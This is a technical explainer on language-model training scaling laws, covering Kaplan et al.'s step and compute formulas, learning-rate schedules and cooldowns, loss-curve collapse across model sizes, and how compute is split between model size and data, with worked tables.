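| Parameters | Converged loss | Minimum steps | Steps at 524,288 tokens per batch | Tokens | Compute (operations) |
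|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.80 | 17,800 | 54,000 | 28 billion | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| 300 million | 2.58 | 6,500 | 19,700 | 10 billion | 1.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| 1 billion | 2.35 | 3,700 | 11,200 | 5.9 billion | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| 3 billion | 2.16 | 2,600 | 8,000 | 4.2 billion | 7.5 × 10¹⁹ |

The 1-billion-parameter model takes about a fifth as many steps as the 100-million-parameter model to reach the same loss, but uses twice the compute. Tripling the size to 3 billion parameters cuts the number of steps by less than a third and more than doubles the compute.

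The larger model's advantage also depends on the target loss. According to the formula, the 1-billion-parameter model reaches a loss of 3.5 in about half the steps the 100-million-parameter model needs, but uses five times the compute. It reaches 2.9 in a tenth of the steps, using the same compute as the smaller model. For any lower target, the larger model needs less compute as well as fewer steps, because the smaller one has almost stopped improving. A model with fewer than about 41 million parameters would never reach 3.0.

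### Fewest steps, fewest tokens and least compute

A team might want to minimise steps because it is short of time, tokens because it is short of text, or compute because it is short of money. These goals call for different choices. At a given batch size, the largest model in the table needs both the fewest steps and the fewest tokens, while the smallest needs the least compute. (By the same formula, the cheapest size of all for this loss is about 145 million parameters.)

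Larger batches reduce the number of training steps but can increase the number of tokens processed. With batches of 10.7 million tokens, ten times the critical size, the 1-billion-parameter model could reach a loss of 3.0 in about 4,000 steps, but it would process 43 billion tokens. With batches of 107,000 tokens, it would need about 40,000 steps but process only 4.3 billion tokens. A large model therefore saves steps when trained with large batches and tokens when trained with small ones. Saving compute calls for a moderate model and small batches.

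Kaplan and colleagues calculated the effect of training a model larger or smaller than the optimal size, the one that reaches a given loss with the least compute. A model 2.2 times the optimal size reaches the same loss in 45 per cent fewer steps but uses 20 per cent more compute. Their formula implies that a model ten times the optimal size would save 72 per cent of the steps but use 2.8 times the compute. A model 0.6 times the optimal size needs nearly 20 per cent more compute and almost twice as many steps. However, a smaller model takes less compute to run after training, which can justify the extra training compute.

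They also compared how many tokens different models needed to reach the same loss, using batches far below the critical size. The smallest model that could reach the loss needed almost 100 times as many tokens as a very large one. The ratio is this large partly because the smallest model has to train almost to convergence, where further progress is extremely slow. Between two models that both reach the loss comfortably, the ratio is closer to the fivefold difference in the table.

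Later work on critical batch size affects one part of this calculation. Kaplan's formula assumes that two models have the same critical batch size at the same loss. If critical batch size instead grows roughly as the square root of the number of tokens, the 1-billion-parameter model, which needs a fifth of the tokens, has a critical batch size less than half that of the 100-million-parameter model. Its minimum number of steps would then be about 45 per cent of the smaller model's, not 21 per cent. With small batches, the ratio of steps equals the ratio of tokens under either assumption. The larger model still needs fewer steps, but it benefits less from very large batches than Kaplan's formula predicts.

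A smaller model can reach a given loss in less training time than a larger one if it trains with larger batches. Bergsma and colleagues estimated several combinations of model size and training data that reach a loss of 2.6, ranging from 150 million parameters and about 90 billion tokens to 2.1 billion parameters and about 4 billion tokens. If training time is proportional to compute divided by batch size, as they first assumed, small models trained on many tokens can be the fastest choice, because the extra tokens allow larger batches. This assumption suits teams that speed up training by splitting each batch across more processors. In real runs with large batches, a 266-million-parameter model trained on 80 tokens per parameter did better on both time and compute than a 610-million-parameter model trained on 20.

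Their second assumption was that processors could carry out all of a model's arithmetic for a token at once. Training time would then depend only on the number of steps, so large models trained for few steps would reach a given loss fastest. Real hardware falls between the two assumptions, since several processors can share the work of one layer but the layers must be computed in order.

### Training curves from larger models and other tasks

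*Megatron-LM* (2019) extends the pattern to larger models than Kaplan's group trained. NVIDIA trained three models, with 355 million to 8.3 billion parameters, for 300,000 steps with batches of 524,288 tokens, and validation perplexity fell noticeably faster in the larger models. All three used the same learning-rate schedule, with a peak of 0.00015, so the difference did not depend on separate tuning for each size.

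The largest model had 23 times as many parameters as the smallest and used roughly 20 times as much processor time per step. Based on the reported training times, a step took about 2.6 seconds on 512 processors for the largest model and 1.1 seconds on 64 processors for the smallest.

Whether the saving in steps outweighs that cost was the question for Li, Wallace and colleagues (2020), in *Train Large, Then Compress*. They studied two tasks. One was English-to-French translation, and the other was masked language modelling, in which a model fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. For the second task they trained versions of RoBERTa, a transformer of this kind, with 3 to 24 layers and widths of 256 to 1,536, on about 3.4 billion words. (Perplexity on hidden words is much lower than on next words, so the two are not comparable.)

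Larger models reached a given validation perplexity in fewer steps, and usually in less time on the same hardware. Both deeper and wider versions of RoBERTa trained faster, and the total number of parameters mattered much more than their shape. Doubling the size of a model less than doubles the time per step, because a processor often spends more time moving data than doing arithmetic.

The largest models no longer saved training time. A translation model with six layers and a width of 2,048 learned more per step than one with a width of 1,024, but more slowly in wall-clock time. This agrees with the formula from Kaplan's group, in which each increase in size saves fewer steps than the last while the computation per step keeps rising.

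Li and colleagues also tried enlarging the batch instead of the model. For a 12-layer RoBERTa, batches between 2,048 and 16,384 sequences gave nearly the same training time. At 128 tokens per sequence, that is 0.26 to 2.1 million tokens, a range that includes Kaplan's estimate of the critical batch size at a loss of 3.0. Li and colleagues advise increasing the batch until it is near the critical size, then using any further resources for a larger model.

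Large models are expensive to run after training. "Train Large, Then Compress" compressed models by storing each parameter with fewer bits and by setting the smallest parameters to zero. Large models lost less accuracy than small ones when compressed this way. For most memory budgets, a heavily compressed large model was more accurate than a lightly compressed small one.

### Learning rates and wider models

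A comparison between model sizes is fair only if each model trains with suitable settings. The learning rate matters most, and the best value for a small model can ruin a large one's training. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models needed lower rates to stay stable. Their rule of thumb gives a rate of 0.00067 for 100 million parameters and 0.00035 for 1 billion. They expected the rule could be improved, and it stops working above 10 billion parameters, where it soon gives negative rates.

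Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, explain why width causes the problem. In a wide network, each number in a layer is a sum over many numbers from the layer before. The contributions from the random initial weights largely cancel, but those from the updates are correlated and add up. In their simplest example, with one hidden layer of n units, a single training step under the usual settings changes the output by an amount proportional to n, so a learning rate that suits a width of 128 is far too high for a width of 8,192. Lowering the rate for the whole network only partly solves the problem, because some layers need a lower rate and others do not.

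The maximal update parametrization sets the starting values and learning rates of each type of layer according to its width. With Adam, for example, the learning rate for the matrices inside the network is proportional to 1/width, while the rate for the input layer stays the same. The aim is for every layer to change by a similar amount at each step, however wide the network is.

One team trained transformers of many widths on a small collection of Wikipedia articles. Under the usual settings, the best learning rate shifted with width, and wider models sometimes had a higher training loss than narrower ones. With the maximal update parametrization, one learning rate was close to the best for all widths, and wider models did better throughout training. Even with a tuned learning rate, the widest models under the usual settings did worse than models of the same width under this parametrization.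 The faster learning of large models is therefore easiest to see when every layer has a suitable learning rate, because extra width can slow learning in a badly scaled network.

The scheme also saves money. Yang and colleagues tuned the settings on a 40-million-parameter model and copied them to a 6.7-billion-parameter model, which did better than the published results for the GPT-3 model of the same size. The tuning cost 7 per cent as much as the full training run. However, according to later research reviewed in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), copying the learning rate this way works mainly early in training, unless the weight decay changes too.

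The learning rate needs to be retuned when the batch size changes. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) trained a small model on 10.4 billion tokens with batches of 256,000 to 2 million tokens. With the best learning rate for each batch size, the final losses were all within 0.004 nats of one another. The best rate rose by nearly half each time the batch size doubled, so using a single rate throughout would have made some batch sizes look worse than they are.

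### When a larger model is not ahead

Kaplan's formula does not describe the beginning of training. The learning rate rose over the first 3,000 steps, and Kaplan and colleagues left this warm-up out of the fit. Even after the warm-up, the formula fits poorly early in training. All models start with a loss close to 10.8 nats, the loss of a uniform guess, and a large model with a lower learning rate may well reduce its loss more slowly at first.

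The same weakness limits the formula's use for very large models. As N grows without limit, the formula's first term goes to zero, leaving a minimum of about 500 steps for a loss of 3.0. With batches of 524,288 tokens, that becomes around 1,500 steps, half the length of the warm-up. For this reason, Kaplan's group warned against trusting the estimates for models far larger than the size that needs the least compute. They also did not try higher learning rates for short runs, where such rates may be safe, so their curves may understate how much a large model can learn in a few thousand steps.

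An unstable design can remove the advantage of larger models. BERT, an earlier model that fills in hidden words, got worse when researchers enlarged it beyond 336 million parameters. *Megatron-LM* traces the problem to the position of layer normalization, an operation that keeps the numbers inside the network at a steady scale. After NVIDIA's team moved it, validation perplexity fell as size increased, from 1.58 at 336 million parameters to 1.30 at 1.3 billion and 1.16 at 3.9 billion.

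Too little training text has a similar effect, which better settings cannot fully remove. Li and colleagues repeated their RoBERTa experiments with 5 per cent and 1 per cent of the data. With 5 per cent, about 170 million words, a 24-layer model trained no faster than a 12-layer one. With 1 per cent, the largest models overfitted and ended with higher validation perplexities than smaller ones, although the 12-layer model still did better than the 3-layer one.

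## How the learning-rate schedule shapes the loss curve

The learning rate usually rises quickly at the start of a training run and falls towards the end, and the fall itself lowers the loss. So the loss halfway through a 100,000-step run usually differs from the final loss of a 50,000-step run, even with the same model and text.

### Why the loss drops when the learning rate falls

At a high learning rate, the noise in each batch's gradient makes the parameters bounce around a low point of the loss surface instead of settling into it.

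An example with one parameter shows how much this costs. Let the loss be ½hθ², where θ is the parameter's distance from its best value and h is the curvature, and let each gradient estimate contain random noise with variance σ². An update with learning rate η multiplies θ by 1 − ηh and adds noise with variance η²σ². The shrinking and the noise balance when the variance of θ is about ησ² / (2h). The average loss is then

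excess loss ≈ ½h × ησ² / (2h) = ησ² / 4

The curvature cancels out, so the excess loss is proportional to the learning rate. A low rate throughout training would keep the excess small, but the parameters would take far too long to reach the minimum.

*Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) derives the same relation for models with many parameters and tests it on small transformers that predict the tokens of an image. The researchers predicted the loss under other schedules by adding 0.21 × (change in learning rate) × (measured gradient noise) to the loss from runs with a constant learning rate. The same coefficient worked for several schedules, model sizes and run lengths, and it is not far from the theoretical value of 0.25.

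*The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025) finds a similar drop in an upper bound on the loss for convex (bowl-shaped) functions. The bound has one term divided by the base learning rate and another multiplied by it, and the second falls suddenly when the rate decays. A transformer's loss surface is not convex, so the bound proves nothing about language models, but it suggests that the drop needs no explanation specific to them.

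### Warm-up, cosine decay and cooldown

Warm-up raises the learning rate from zero to its peak, usually linearly over the first few hundred or few thousand steps. Gradients are very large at this stage, and the loss falls steeply. *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (Tissue, Wang and Wang, 2024) found that in 20,000-step runs, validation loss fell faster and ended lower with 500 warm-up steps than with 100 or none.

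After warm-up, many models use a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate along half a cosine wave:

η(t) = η_min + ½ × (η_max − η_min) × (1 + cos(πt / T))

Here t is the number of steps since warm-up and T is the planned length. If the final rate is 10 per cent of the peak, a common choice, the rate is 87 per cent of the peak a quarter of the way through, 55 per cent at the halfway point and 23 per cent at three quarters. The falling rate helps over most of the run, so the loss curve has no obvious break.

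Another schedule, called warmup-stable-decay, holds the learning rate at its peak and lowers it to zero only in a final cooldown. The loss falls slowly while the rate is constant, then drops sharply when the cooldown begins. Extrapolating from the constant phase would therefore overestimate the final loss, while extrapolating from the cooldown would greatly overestimate how much further training could lower it.

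Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, compared a constant learning rate followed by a cooldown with a cosine schedule on a 210-million-parameter model. With the best peak rate for each, a cooldown over the last 20 per cent of steps gave almost the same final loss as the cosine at several run lengths. The best peak rate for the constant schedule was about half that for the cosine. Cooldowns longer than 20 per cent lowered the loss little further, and in a 200,000-step run a cooldown of only 5 per cent nearly matched the cosine. The two schedules also matched at 8 billion parameters, though that run was short, at 12 billion tokens.

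Two further experiments by Hägele and colleagues fit the noise explanation. They took the parameters before and after a cooldown and measured the loss at points on the straight line between them. The loss fell smoothly along this line, so the cooldown had moved the model into a nearby region of lower loss with no barrier in between. They also averaged the parameters over many steps at a constant learning rate, which cancels some of the random movement. The averaged model had a much lower loss than the unaveraged model, though not as low as after a cooldown.

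### Kaplan's test and Hoffmann's objection

Kaplan and colleagues tried a range of schedules on a 3-million-parameter model, including cosine decay, linear decay, and faster and slower decays. They concluded that the choice hardly mattered as long as the sum of the learning rates over the run was large enough and the schedule had a warm-up and a final decay to almost zero.

Repeated runs varied by about 0.05 nats, so this test could reveal only large effects. It also compared final losses, so it could not show whether the loss partway through a run was a fair measure. The condition about the final decay matters because decaying the learning rate all the way to zero tended to give a fixed improvement near the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues therefore stopped short of zero in these tests.

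In Kaplan and colleagues' standard run, the learning rate followed a cosine schedule that reached zero at the last of the 250,000 steps. At step 50,000 the rate was still about 91 per cent of its peak, while a run planned for 50,000 steps would have finished at zero. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) objected that losses measured partway through such a schedule are too high and make short training runs look less effective than they are. They thought this had contributed to Kaplan's preference for very large models, although later work puts more weight on other causes.

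To support the objection, Hoffmann and colleagues trained models with cosine schedules between 1 and 5 times as long as the actual run. The final loss was clearly worse when the schedule was more than 25 per cent longer than the run. Their main experiments also support the objection. They trained each model size with four schedule lengths, the longest 16 times the shortest, and found the lowest loss any run reached for each amount of compute. All of these lowest losses came from the last 15 per cent of a run.

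### One run for many durations

If a cosine schedule has to match the length of the run, measuring a model at four durations takes four runs from scratch. With a constant learning rate, researchers need only one long run, because they can save checkpoints along the way and give each a short cooldown. They can also extend the main run past its planned end by resuming from a checkpoint saved before the cooldown. Extending a finished cosine run is harder, because its final learning rate is too low for much progress and raising it again makes the loss spike.

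Hägele and colleagues tested this with models of 33 million to 360 million parameters, each at 10, 20 and 30 tokens per parameter. The cooled-down checkpoints had nearly the same perplexity as separate cosine runs and took roughly half the compute.

They also estimated the compute saving for the Chinchilla study, assuming training durations of 10, 15, 20 and 25 tokens per parameter. Four separate runs would process a total of 70 tokens per parameter, while one run to 25, plus separate cooldowns of 1, 1.5 and 2 for the shorter durations, would process 29.5. Across all the model sizes, compute would fall by 58 per cent, from 5.59 × 10²³ to 2.36 × 10²³ operations.

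### Formulas that predict the whole curve

A formula that includes the schedule can use every point on a loss curve, finished or not. Tissue and colleagues propose

L = L₀ + A × S₁^(−α) − C × S₂

L₀ is the loss that a model of this size would approach at a constant rate. S₁ is the sum of the learning rates at all steps so far, a rough measure of how far the parameters have moved. S₂ measures how much the rate has fallen, with a delay:

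S₂ = Σᵢ Σₖ (ηₖ₋₁ − ηₖ) × λ^(i−k)

The outer sum runs over the steps i so far and the inner sum over the steps k up to i. With λ = 0.999, the value Tissue and colleagues use, most of the benefit of cutting the learning rate arrives over the next few thousand steps. They included the delay because the loss in their experiments kept falling for a while after the rate started to rise again. They could not find the cause, but ruled out one of the optimizer's memory settings.

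They fitted the formula to two 20,000-step runs of a 594-million-parameter model, one with a constant rate and one with a cosine. The batches held 4 million tokens and the peak rate was 0.0002. The result was

L = 2.628 + 0.429 × S₁^(−0.550) − 0.411 × S₂

It predicted the loss in 60,000-step runs with unseen schedules with an average error of about 0.2 per cent, or roughly 0.005 nats. One of those schedules raised and lowered the learning rate several times.

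In this fit, lowering the learning rate from its peak to zero eventually reduces the loss by 0.411 × 1,000 × 0.0002 = 0.082 nats. The table applies the formula to four situations, ignoring warm-up and assuming both decays end at zero. The last column goes beyond the 60,000 steps of the main test.

| Situation | Loss at 20,000 steps | Loss at 60,000 steps | Loss at 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
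| Constant rate, no cooldown yet | 2.828 | 2.737 | 2.711 |
| Halfway through a cosine twice as long | 2.814 | 2.710 | 2.680 |
| End of a cosine of this length | 2.840 | 2.706 | 2.667 |
| Constant rate with a linear cooldown over the last 20 per cent | 2.778 | 2.669 | 2.637 |

At 100,000 steps, a cooldown lowers the loss by 0.074 nats, which reduces perplexity by about 7 per cent. A reading taken halfway through a longer cosine schedule is 0.013 nats higher than the loss from a cosine that finishes at that step, as Hoffmann's group warned. At 20,000 steps, however, the mid-run reading is 0.026 nats lower, because the finished cosine has spent so much of its short run at low learning rates that the parameters have not moved far enough. Tissue and colleagues also saw a constant rate beat a cosine in some of their short runs. A mid-run reading can therefore be too high or too low, depending on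 the length of the run and the peak learning rate.

The table also shows a loss about 0.03 nats lower with the cooldown than with the cosine at 100,000 steps, but both schedules use the same peak learning rate. When Hägele's group tuned the peak for each schedule, they found almost no difference between the two.

Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, keep the same general structure but change the term for the falling rate:

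L(t) = L₀ + A × (S₁ + S_W)^(−α) − B × Σₖ (ηₖ₋₁ − ηₖ) × [1 − (C × ηₖ^(−γ) × Sₖ + 1)^(−β)]

S_W is the sum of the learning rates during warm-up, S₁ is the sum since warm-up, and Sₖ is the sum from step k onwards. Each cut in the learning rate can lower the loss by up to B times the size of the cut. The bracketed term starts near 0 and approaches 1 as training continues, so each cut takes effect gradually.

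This formula differs from the earlier one in how gradually the loss falls after the learning rate drops. Luo and colleagues trained a model for 8,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003 and then switched to 0.00009. The extra fall in loss after the switch grew towards about 0.09 nats, but it approached that limit more slowly than an exponential would. The formula from Tissue's group implies an exponential in this case, but a power law fitted the results well.

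For each of three model sizes, Luo and colleagues fitted the formula to three runs: two of 24,000 steps, one with a constant learning rate and one with a cosine schedule, and one of 16,000 steps whose learning rate dropped once, to 30 per cent of its earlier value. They then predicted the loss curves of runs with other schedules and lengths of up to 72,000 steps, and did the same with the formula from Tissue's group.

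| Model size | Average error, Tissue and colleagues (nats) | Average error, Luo and colleagues (nats) | Worst error, Tissue | Worst error, Luo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 0.0047 | 0.0039 | 0.47% | 0.40% |
| 100 million | 0.0068 | 0.0038 | 0.94% | 0.58% |
| 400 million | 0.0071 | 0.0053 | 1.00% | 0.70% |

Both formulas are accurate enough for most planning. Cosine runs that differed only in their random seed varied by about 0.001 nats, so the formulas could still be made somewhat more accurate. Luo's formula becomes less accurate at higher peak rates and in long runs.

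Its advantage is clearer in finding better schedules. Luo and colleagues searched for the schedule with the lowest predicted final loss. The schedule they found held the rate at its peak and then lowered it almost to zero, roughly in proportion to (1 − x)^1.5, where x is the fraction of the decay completed. In real runs, its final loss was more than 0.02 nats lower than the cosine schedule's, a difference too small for Kaplan's test to have detected. They also proved that the same search with the formula from Tissue's group leads to a degenerate schedule. A likely weakness of that formula is that S₂ can keep growing after the rate has almost reached zero, when the parameters barely move.

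### When loss curves of different sizes coincide

Loss curves from models of different sizes start to look alike when plotted against the fraction of training completed. Qiu and colleagues found that they can coincide almost exactly. They subtracted an estimate of the irreducible loss E from each curve and divided the remainder by its final value:

normalized loss = (L(x) − E) / (L(1) − E)

where x runs from 0 to 1. The models had 10 million to 80 million parameters and predicted image tokens or chess moves, so this first evidence did not come from ordinary text.

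For a constant learning rate, the result follows from a standard scaling law. Suppose the loss after D tokens is L = E + a × D^(−μ) + b × N^(−ν). The D term is the loss from limited training and the N term is the loss from limited size. For a fixed amount of compute, N × D is constant, and the lowest loss occurs where μ × a × D^(−μ) = ν × b × N^(−ν). At the end of a compute-optimal run, the training term is therefore always r = ν/μ times the size term. At fraction x of the run, the training term is larger by a factor of x^(−μ), which gives

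normalized loss = (r × x^(−μ) + 1) / (r + 1)

A decaying learning rate changes the shape of the loss curve by nearly the same factor for every model size N.

When the learning rate decayed to zero, the normalized curves of different models differed by less than the random variation between repeated runs of a single model, for up to the last half of training. Dividing each curve by its own final loss makes this possible because it cancels much of the random variation that persists to the end of a run. The curves no longer matched when the settings were scaled badly. In one test on chess, increasing the training tokens as N^1.2 instead of the optimal N^1.02 made the final losses only slightly worse, but the curves visibly separated.

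Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, extended the finding to language models of about 100 million to 3.9 billion parameters. They scaled each layer's settings with the maximal update parametrization or an extension of it. Three things then had to match across sizes: the shape of the schedule, the number of tokens per parameter, and a quantity they call the AdamW timescale,

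τ = B / (η × w × D)

where B is the batch size, η the peak learning rate, w the weight decay and D the number of training tokens. Because weight decay keeps shrinking the parameters, old updates gradually fade. The timescale is roughly the fraction of the run for which an update still counts. A small τ makes the loss fall quickly at first but leaves more noise for the final decay to remove. Its best value depends on the number of tokens per parameter and not on model size, so researchers can tune it on a small model. The curves of Meta's Llama 2 models, which differ in both τ and tokens per parameter, do not coincide.

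The loss curves of a model family can coincide even if the family divides its compute poorly between size and data. Bergsma's models matched closely at 80 tokens per parameter, although the compute-optimal ratio is usually estimated at about 20. The match depends on keeping the ratio the same for every size. It was also best without subtracting any irreducible loss, which the derivation above does not explain. These were training losses, and at 234 tokens per parameter the larger models' training loss drifted below the shared curve late in the run, while their loss on held-out text stayed in line with projections.

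The shared curve helped Bergsma and colleagues find a fault in a 1.8-billion-parameter run. The final loss of an unfinished run is unknown, so they chose the value that best aligned the section between 25 and 50 per cent of training with the curve of a smaller model. The smoothed training loss did not visibly rise until 90 per cent of the way through, but comparison with a 500-million-parameter model showed that the run had started to go wrong at about 60 per cent, just when the job had restarted on a different allocation of processors. They traced the problem to a numerical error in the loss code that occurred only when the processors handled batches in pieces of certain sizes. After they fixed it and restarted from an earlier checkpoint, the new run followed the reference curve.

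The same alignment can be used to forecast the final loss early in training, so choosing settings takes less compute. In tests of several weight-decay values, the forecasts identified a setting at or very near the best after 30 per cent of training for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and after 10 per cent for a 3.3-billion-parameter one. Picking the run with the lowest loss at the 30 per cent point failed for the smaller model, because curves with different timescales can cross later in training.

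## How Kaplan et al. divided compute between model size and data

A team can calculate its training compute C in advance from the number of processors it has and how long it can use them. Since C ≈ 6 × N × D, choosing the parameter count N fixes the number of training tokens D. With 10²¹ operations, the team could train a 1-billion-parameter model on 170 billion tokens or a 10-billion-parameter model on 17 billion. The larger model has a lower converged loss, but its training would stop far above that loss, while the smaller model would end close to its own.

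Kaplan et al. fitted a formula that predicts loss from model size and training steps, which can be used to find the best balance between the two for a given compute budget. The table applies the formula to a budget of 10²¹ operations, assuming batches small enough to waste no compute.

| Parameters | Tokens | Converged loss | Loss when the compute runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 560 billion | 2.57 | 2.60 |
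| 1 billion | 170 billion | 2.35 | 2.43 |
| 3 billion | 56 billion | 2.16 | 2.36 |
| 10 billion | 17 billion | 1.97 | 2.43 |
| 30 billion | 5.6 billion | 1.81 | 2.62 |

The loss is lowest near 3 billion parameters. A model about three times that size, or about a third of it, ends only 0.07 nats higher.

### Deriving the optimal split

Kaplan and colleagues located this minimum for any amount of compute with a short piece of calculus. Their formula adds a size term, which is the converged loss, to a training term, which is the loss that more steps could still remove. A run with very small batches needs B_crit × S_min tokens, where B_crit is the critical batch size and S_min the minimum number of steps. Its compute is therefore C = 6 × N × B_crit × S_min. Solving for S_min and substituting it into the formula gives

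L = (6.5 × 10¹³ / N)^0.077 + (2,100 × 6 × N × B_crit / C)^0.76

If N rises by 1 per cent while C stays fixed, the size term falls by 0.077 per cent of its value. The training term rises by 0.76 per cent of its value, because the same compute now pays for fewer steps. (B_crit depends on the loss, but at the minimum a small change in N leaves the loss unchanged, so B_crit stays constant too.) The loss is lowest where the two effects cancel:

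−(0.077 / N) × size term + (0.76 / N) × training term = 0

training term = (0.077 / 0.76) × size term ≈ 0.10 × size term

Training should therefore stop when the loss is about 10 per cent above the converged loss, whatever the amount of compute.

The same condition determines how model size, training steps and batch size should grow as the loss L falls. If the two terms keep a fixed ratio, each is proportional to L, so the parameter count must grow as L^(−1/0.077), or L^(−13.0), and the number of steps as L^(−1/0.76), or L^(−1.3). The critical batch size grows as L^(−4.8). Compute is proportional to the product of all three, so it grows as L^(−19.1). Lowering the loss by 1 per cent therefore requires about 14 per cent more parameters, 5 per cent larger batches and 1.3 per cent more steps, or 21 per cent more compute in total.

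Dividing each exponent by 19.1 gives the growth with compute: C^0.68 for parameters, C^0.25 for batch size and C^0.07 for steps. Kaplan and colleagues also found the best model size for each amount of compute directly from their training runs. These fits gave

- parameters: N ∝ C^0.73
- batch size: B ∝ C^0.24
- steps: S ∝ C^0.03
- tokens (batch size × steps): D ∝ C^0.27

The exponent for steps is so small that Kaplan's group thought it might really be zero.

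*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 paper, restates the fits with compute (C) measured in single operations. The optimal number of parameters is N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73, and the number of training tokens is D = 4.6 × 10⁴ × C^0.27. If compute rises 100-fold, from 10²¹ to 10²³ operations, the optimal model grows by a factor of 100^0.73, or 29, from 7.7 billion to 220 billion parameters. The tokens grow by a factor of 100^0.27, or 3.5, from 22 billion to 75 billion. Because the batch size triples, the number of steps rises by only 15 per cent. This is convenient because steps must run one after another, while many processors can share a large batch.

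The two methods agree better on the exponents than on the model size. For 10²¹ operations, the direct fit gives 7.7 billion parameters, while the minimum in the table above is near 3 billion. According to the formula, the larger model's loss is only 0.04 nats higher. When losses differ this little, a modest measurement error can shift the apparent optimum a long way.

In experiments at Baidu in 2017, Hestness et al. found that data had to grow faster than model size N, as N^1.45. Kaplan et al.'s exponents imply that it should grow more slowly than model size, as N^0.37. However, Hestness et al. were looking for the best model for a given amount of data, while Kaplan et al. were looking for the best use of a given amount of compute.

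### Stopping short of convergence

Researchers at the time usually trained a model until it had almost stopped improving. Kaplan and colleagues took stopping at 2 per cent above the converged loss as typical of this practice and compared it with their own rule of stopping at 10 per cent above. Reaching the same loss under their rule takes a model with 2.7 times as many parameters, but 7.7 times fewer updates and 65 per cent less compute.

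To reach a loss of 3.0 nats, the usual practice would be to train a model of about 54 million parameters, whose converged loss is 2.94. This would take at least 87,000 steps, most of them to remove the last few hundredths of a nat. A model of 145 million parameters, whose converged loss is 2.72, passes 3.0 after about 11,400 steps, while its loss is still falling quickly. Training it further would improve it, but the extra compute would be better used on an even larger model.

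Kaplan and colleagues concluded that "Big models may be more important than big data." But their comparison includes only training compute, and the larger model takes 2.7 times as much compute to run afterwards.

### Loss against compute, and the test with GPT-3

When a team divides its compute in the best way, the loss depends on compute alone. Kaplan's group first measured this relation with their standard batch of 524,288 tokens and found an exponent of 0.057. That batch is too large for models with a high loss. By their formula for the critical batch size, a run that ended at 5.0 nats used 6.6 times the compute it needed, and one that ended at 3.0 nats used 1.5 times. The waste made small runs look worse than necessary and the curve too steep. After correcting for it, they obtained

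L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

where C is the minimum compute in petaflop-days. The exponent is close to the 1/19.1, or 0.052, from the derivation. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11 per cent, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

This law has no floor. Pearce and Song found that a law without a floor fits better when the compute count excludes embeddings, as Kaplan et al.'s does, and that one with a floor fits better when the count includes them. They suggest this may be why Kaplan et al. chose the simpler formula.

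GPT-3 extended the test to about 100 times more compute. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens of filtered web pages, books and Wikipedia. The smallest took 2.6 petaflop-days and the largest, which is the model known as GPT-3, took 3,640. The validation losses stayed close to a power law, with only a slight departure at the top, if any. The fitted curve, which *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) quotes, is

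L(C) = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

At 3,640 petaflop-days, this gives a loss of 1.73 nats, a perplexity of 5.7, while Kaplan's law gives 1.76 nats. The figures come from different mixtures of text and different context lengths, so the near match is partly luck, but the exponents of 0.048 and 0.050 agree well.

The GPT-3 results are good evidence for the relation between loss and compute, but much weaker evidence for Kaplan's division of compute. Testing that division would have required a second large model with the same compute and a different split, such as 58 billion parameters and 900 billion tokens. All eight models also used a schedule that lowered the learning rate over 260 billion tokens, so losses from early in a run are higher than they would be with a schedule matched to that shorter run, a problem Hoffmann's group later pointed out.

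Brown and colleagues used Kaplan's analysis to justify training "much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical". Their 2.7-billion-parameter model and the largest version of RoBERTa each took roughly 50 petaflop-days of compute, but RoBERTa had only 355 million parameters and processed 2 trillion tokens. Even so, their largest model, GPT-3, was smaller than Kaplan's formula would have made it. For GPT-3's compute, the formula gives about 450 billion parameters and fewer than 120 billion tokens.

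### Images, video and mathematics

In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) extended this analysis beyond text by training transformers to predict the tokens of images, video, images paired with captions, and mathematics problems. The optimal model size grew as a power of compute for each type of data, with exponents between 0.64 and 0.75. They concluded that the amount of training data should grow roughly as N^0.4, where N is model size.

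The trends in loss were less uniform. For most of this data, a power law fit the loss only after the researchers subtracted a floor, and the exponent for the remainder ranged from 0.10 to 0.19. On 8 × 8 pixel images, models with about a billion parameters came within a few nats per image of the estimated floor. For language, the researchers could not get a usable estimate of the floor, even from the GPT-3 models.

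Henighan's group was surprised that the exponents for model size depended so little on the kind of data. But one laboratory produced all of them in much the same way, by reading the lowest loss for each amount of compute off a set of training curves, so a flaw in that method could affect the results for both images and text. The group also had not yet trained models in the range where following the advice would mean using far fewer tokens than parameters.

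### Where the laws contradict each other

Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their own laws could not all hold indefinitely. The conflict involves a further formula, for the lowest loss that a limited dataset allows:

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

To measure how loss depends on the amount of data, Kaplan et al. trained a model of about 700 million parameters on subsets of their text, each of 22 million tokens or more, and stopped each run when the test loss no longer fell. These runs could pass over the same text many times, so a run that sees each token once should not reach a lower loss on the same amount of text.

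If data grows as slowly as Kaplan et al. advise, however, the predicted loss eventually falls below this limit. The table uses the published fits and assumes training at the critical batch size, which takes twice the minimum compute.

| Minimum compute (petaflop-days) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss predicted from compute | Lowest loss the tokens allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 billion | 20 billion | 2.66 | 2.12 |
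| 100 | 37 billion | 69 billion | 2.11 | 1.88 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 trillion | 240 billion | 1.68 | 1.67 |
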